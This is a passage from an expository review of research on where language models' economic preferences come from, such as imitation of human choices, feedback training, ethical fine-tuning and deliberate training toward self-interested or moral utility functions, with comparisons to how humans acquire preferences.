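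A model could get a preference by imitating human choices in its training text, by recognising a published experiment, or by learning from the ratings in feedback training. A developer could also train the preference into it on purpose. More than one of these can affect the same answer.

### Imitating human choices

In pre-training, a model learns to predict what people write, including about their decisions. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested how readily GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 (72B) copy human choices described in a prompt. They invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, with an exchange rate of one to one.

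In one version, the prompt reported that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. If a Tana is worth *v* Tenits to someone, this choice means that

11 > 12v, so v < 0.92

She therefore values Tenits more. In the other version, people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, which means only that

12 > 11v, so v < 1.09

This choice doesn't show a preference for Tenits, because someone who values the currencies equally would also make it, as would someone who likes Tanas 5% more.

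The models then chose between a sure amount in one currency and a coin flip that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. They favoured sure amounts in the currency that people had chosen, about equally strongly in both versions. In the second version, GPT-4o always inferred in its explanations that people liked that currency more. The models copied people less often when doing so meant giving up more money. In the first version, 37.5% of runs took a sure 10 in the favoured currency but not in the other. When the sure amount was 5, half of what the coin flip paid, 17% of runs did so.

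Yechiam and Tarabeih call the inference in the second version illogical, but their prompt gave some support for it. The most informative of the four choices in the prompt, 413 Tenits over 407 Tanas, implies that *v* is below 1.015. The prompt also said of the two currencies that people "tend to treat them differently". If they do, *v* isn't 1, so it is almost certainly below 1. People might draw the same conclusion from this prompt, but the study had no human participants.

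The second test concerned loss aversion, λ, the weight of losses relative to equal gains. Each model read the abstract of one of three reviews of human experiments, which put the average λ at 1.96, 1.31 or 1.07. It then accepted or rejected coin flips in which it could win $6 or lose between $2 and $10. GPT-4o's λ was 1.79 after it read the abstract reporting 1.96, and 1.04 after the one reporting 1.07, so it would risk up to about $3.40 to win $6 in the first case and $5.80 in the second. Qwen's λ fell only from 1.17 to 1.05. Both models' λ followed the same order as the averages in the abstracts, but only GPT-4o's came close to the reported values.

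In a similar test with a made-up experiment, the number of participants hardly mattered. The models copied the choices of 43 people as much as those of 10,583.

Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that scientific papers about biases can become self-fulfilling prophecies in language models. Their evidence is indirect, because they put the papers' abstracts in the prompt and told the models to answer using only that information, which left little else to base an answer on. Without an abstract, GPT-4o's λ was only 1.09, although its training data very likely included many papers that put the human figure near 2. If training on such papers directly shaped its choices, we would expect a higher λ.

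In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) changed the training of two pre-trained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. The models' developers had fine-tuned them on different sets of instructions and answers, and the two had ended up with different biases. Fine-tuning had raised T5's score for the certainty effect, an excessive attraction to sure outcomes, from 0.09 to 0.17 and lowered OLMo's from 0 to −0.13, on a scale from −1 to 1.

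The researchers fine-tuned each model three times on its own data and three times on the other's, then measured 32 biases. Models with the same pre-training had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. A comparison of Llama 2 and Mistral models supported this result.

This is good evidence that much of a model's pattern of biases is in place before it becomes an assistant. It doesn't show that human choices in the training text cause the biases, because OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design. The list of biases includes loss aversion but not generosity towards a stranger. Imitation would also fit Bini and colleagues' finding that larger or more advanced models answer preference questions more like people.

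### Recognising the experiment

A model that imitates people in general should behave like them in unfamiliar situations too, but one that recognises a particular experiment may give the published answer there and a quite different one elsewhere.

Araujo and Uhlig call this possibility "Parrot Mode", and judge from the written rationales in their ultimatum games that it played little or no role. Rationales are weak evidence, since a model could repeat a known result without mentioning it. Comparing the models' answers with published results is more informative. Most models in Cook and colleagues' dictator game gave far more than people do, so they weren't accurately repeating published dictator game results. They could still have been repeating a result from the ultimatum game, where the most common offer is half.

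Researchers try to rule out recognition of the experiment by disguising the task. They keep the payoffs and change the story, as Cook and colleagues did with yen and rent, or replace famous numbers with new ones, as Tak and colleagues did with gambles. A model's choice should change in the disguised version if it came from memory of the experiment, and stay the same if it came from a preference about the payoffs.

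A new story also brings in new customs, such as what landlords usually charge, and these can change the answer too. Giving people the same disguised task would show how much change is normal for humans.

The opposite approach is to keep the familiar story and change the payoffs. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, gave GPT-4o six versions of a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move. As the payoffs changed, the share of people who cooperated as first player ranged from 18 to 43%. GPT-4o cooperated in 94 to 100% of runs in every version. It seems to have responded more to the type of game than to the payoffs, but it didn't reproduce how people play that game.

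### Ratings and generosity

Many researchers suspect that GPT-4o and similar models are so cooperative because of training on human feedback. If raters like kind and fair answers, this training will make such answers more common. A formula that Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, take from earlier work describes the ideal result of the usual method:

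new P(x) ∝ old P(x) × exp(r(x)/γ)

P(x) is the probability of an answer *x*, and r(x) is its predicted rating. The number γ measures how strongly the training holds the model to its earlier behaviour.

Suppose a model would keep the whole pot in 60% of dictator games and split it equally in 40%, and that the equal split is rated one point higher. Equal splits rise to 83% with a γ of 0.5 and to 99% with a γ of 0.2. If raters do mildly prefer equal splits, training on their ratings could therefore make a model both more generous and less varied than the people whose writing it learned from.

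Several papers attribute models' preferences to feedback training without testing that explanation. Araujo and Uhlig say feedback training is the likely cause of offers above half, but qualify this with "if indeed". *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) draws a firmer conclusion from its finding that GPT-4o bargained in much the same way when another model reworded the prompts. It says GPT-4o's differences from people are "structural properties of the model's RLHF tuning" (reinforcement learning from human feedback). But stable behaviour across wordings could equally come from pre-training.

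Shapira and colleagues compared 120 pairs of models. Each pair had a base model, which had only been pre-trained, and an aligned version that its developer had trained further, typically on example answers and then on preferences between answers. The researchers showed both models the history of a game up to a human player's decision and recorded the probability each gave to the player's options. For each type of model, the table counts the pairs in which its probabilities correlated better with people's choices. It leaves out pairs in which both models predicted poorly or either gave too little probability to valid answers.

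| Human decisions | Base model better | Aligned model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over several rounds | 75 | 4 |
| Repeated persuasion by a seller | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated two-player games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot two-player games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Even within the bargaining game, aligned models did better in the first round (61 pairs to 32), but base models did better from the second round on (82 to 4). Shapira and colleagues conclude that alignment teaches models how people should behave, and that this works until players start rewarding each other and retaliating.

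However, they use "should" in two senses. They say raters approve of cooperative and fair answers, but in the one-shot games the aligned models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, where each player's strategy is the best reply to the other's. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players defect at equilibrium. So the results don't show that alignment makes models expect more kindness. The results also concern predictions about people, and a model can predict retaliation accurately without retaliating when it plays.

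Having base models play the games would test more directly whether feedback training causes excess generosity, but this is hard to do. When Shapira and colleagues removed the structured answer format from their prompts, base models put less than 10% of their probability on valid answers. Until someone runs this test, the claim remains a plausible conjecture. Feedback training can't be the full explanation, because o3-mini and o4-mini, two reasoning models from GPT-4o's developer, almost never cooperated in Lu and colleagues' games.

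### Ethical training and caution about risk

In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) tested more directly how further training affects risk-taking. They first measured the risk preferences of 50 models and found that those with better safety rankings tended to be more cautious. The relationship was weak, with the safety ranking accounting for about 9% of the variation in two of the tasks.

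They then fine-tuned five models on 178 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers, such as declining to explain how to make a bomb. The table shows the results for Mistral 7B, the model whose ethical answers improved most.

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stated willingness to take risks (0 to 10) | 6.28 | 4.05 |
| Amount of $10 placed on a risky bet | $5.65 | $1.05 |
| Riskiness of the chosen gamble (1 to 6) | 4.05 | 2.00 |
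| Investment in a market fund (0 to 10) | 5.84 | 3.49 |

The risky bet had a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the stake and a 67% chance of losing it, an average gain of about 15 cents per dollar. Someone who cared only about the average gain would have bet all $10. With $100 to bet, Mistral staked an average of $58.75 before training and nothing after it. Training on the honest or helpful examples alone also made it describe itself as risk-averse every time, so the shift toward risk aversion doesn't depend on examples about danger.

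Ouyang and colleagues interpret this as a lasting aversion to risk, because the fully trained Mistral bet nothing even when they told it to love risk. But the model seems to have largely stopped responding to such instructions. In the market-fund task, it invested 3.92 when told to love risk, 3.43 when told to be neutral and 3.61 when told to avoid risk. Its score on a general intelligence test changed little, from 29% to 25%, but its score on a sentiment-judging test fell from 70% to 17%. So some of the apparent caution could come from damage caused by the fine-tuning. Training another copy on the same number of ethically neutral conversations would help to separate risk aversion from damage.

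The paper's main estimate is that a 10% increase in a model's ethics score reduces its risk-taking by 2 to 8%. This is based on hundreds of answers from each of five models. More answers from the same five models make the estimate of each model's change more precise, but they can't show whether the relationship holds for other models.

The training also differed from what companies do with human feedback. Ouyang and colleagues started with models that developers had already trained as assistants, then had them imitate good answers, which is usually an early stage of feedback training. Their results show that a small amount of ethical training can change choices about money, but not that feedback training made ordinary assistants cautious.

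### Training towards a chosen utility function

If training can change preferences by accident, it should also be able to change them on purpose. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama towards a target level of risk aversion. Lu and colleagues trained one version of GPT-4o to be self-interested and another to be moral.

The self-interested version should maximise its own expected payoff, given what it believes its partner will do. The moral version follows an idea from Immanuel Kant, that one should act only in ways one would want everyone to act. Its utility is

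U = (1 − k) × (own expected payoff, given beliefs about the partner) + k × (own expected payoff if the partner used the same strategy)

Lu and colleagues set *k* to one half. They assumed that 33% of partners cooperate when they move first, 28% cooperate in reply to cooperation, and 11% cooperate in reply to defection, which is how people behaved in an earlier experiment.

One of their training examples pays both players 81 if they cooperate and 38 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the cooperator gets 34. A self-interested player who moves first compares

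cooperate: 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2

defect: 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7

She cooperates when she moves first and always defects when she moves second. She is equally likely to have either role, so this plan earns her 51.2 on average, compared with 49.7 for a plan that reciprocates cooperation.

The moral player also asks what would happen if both players used her plan. If both cooperated when moving first and defected when moving second, each would average 62, halfway between 34 and 90. If both repaid cooperation, each would get 81. With equal weight on both parts of the formula, the first plan scores 56.6 and the second 65.3, so she repays cooperation.

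The researchers trained each version on 400 such examples, all prisoner's dilemmas with the reasoning written out. They then tested both versions on three games, two of which were not in the training data. The table compares both versions with the original GPT-4o and with the 112 people in the earlier experiment.

| Choice | People | GPT-4o | Self-interested version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
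| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate first | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: repay cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Trust game: invest | 44% | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Trust game: return money | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Ultimatum game: offer an equal split | 51% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Ultimatum game: accept an unequal split | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

The training clearly changed the model, but neither version fully followed its utility function. A self-interested player would never return money in this trust game, yet the self-interested version did so more than half the time. It also always rejected the most unequal ultimatum offer, although accepting would have earned it 15 points instead of 10. According to Lu and colleagues, a player with the moral utility function should propose an unequal split and accept any offer, but the moral version always proposed an equal split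 and rejected about half of the unequal offers.

Even in the prisoner's dilemma, the self-interested version cooperated first when its stated beliefs implied that defecting would be more profitable. Lu and colleagues suggest that their training examples included too many games in which cooperating first was the best choice. The model may have learned to repeat that common answer as well as to calculate the best one.

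Telling GPT-4o to be self-interested or moral worked less well. It kept cooperating at high rates under both instructions and responded little to the payoffs. Abels and colleagues had more success instructing newer models, so this may be a limitation of GPT-4o more than of prompting.

### Earlier uses of behavioural economics in training

Researchers put behavioural formulas into AI training before they began measuring language models' preferences. In *Inequity Aversion Improves Cooperation in Intertemporal Social Dilemmas* (2018), Hughes, Leibo and colleagues trained simple agents to play video games in which selfish play ruins a shared resource. Such agents normally learn to maximise their own reward. Hughes and colleagues subtracted Fehr and Schmidt's penalties for having less and for having more than others from each agent's reward. They calculated the penalties from running averages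 of recent rewards because players earned at different times. Some groups of agents then learned to cooperate where purely selfish agents had failed.

In *KTO* (2024), Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues used prospect theory to train language models on answers that people had marked as good or bad. Their training objective values each answer relative to a reference point, with diminishing returns in both directions, and can give bad answers more weight than good ones. The formula describes the people who judge the answers, so a model trained this way won't necessarily be loss-averse when it gambles. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) also applied economic ideas to training, and reported large gains in harmlessness with little or no loss of helpfulness. Like *KTO*, it aimed to improve the assistant rather than give it particular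 economic preferences.

### Where people's preferences come from

People also learn from those around them. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies and found that average offers ranged from 26 to 58% of the stake (*In Search of Homo Economicus*, 2001). Offers were higher where people traded more in markets and depended more on cooperation in their work. Learning from others is the closest human parallel to imitation in AI training, although people learn norms about sharing by living with them, and others may punish them for a low offer.

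Experiments can also test how upbringing affects preferences. In *The Formation of Prosociality* (2020), Kosse, Deckers and colleagues randomly assigned mentors to German primary-school children for about a year. The mentored children became more prosocial, and the difference was still there two years after the programme ended.

Biological influences on preferences have no obvious counterpart in a language model. Cesarini, Dawes and colleagues compared identical and fraternal twins in *Genetic Variation in Preferences for Giving and Risk Taking* (2009), and attributed about a fifth of the variation in both giving and risk taking to genes. A language model does not inherit traits from ancestors who had to find food or keep allies, but it learns from text written by people who did.

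Real consequences also change people. Ouyang and colleagues compare their fine-tuning with Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel's finding that living through poor stock-market returns makes people less willing to take financial risks for years afterwards. Losing a bet in an experiment doesn't change a language model's parameters. Ratings during training do, but they reward answers that people like, whether or not those answers would make money. Hughes and colleagues' agents were more like people in this respect, because what they earned in a game changed how they played it next time.
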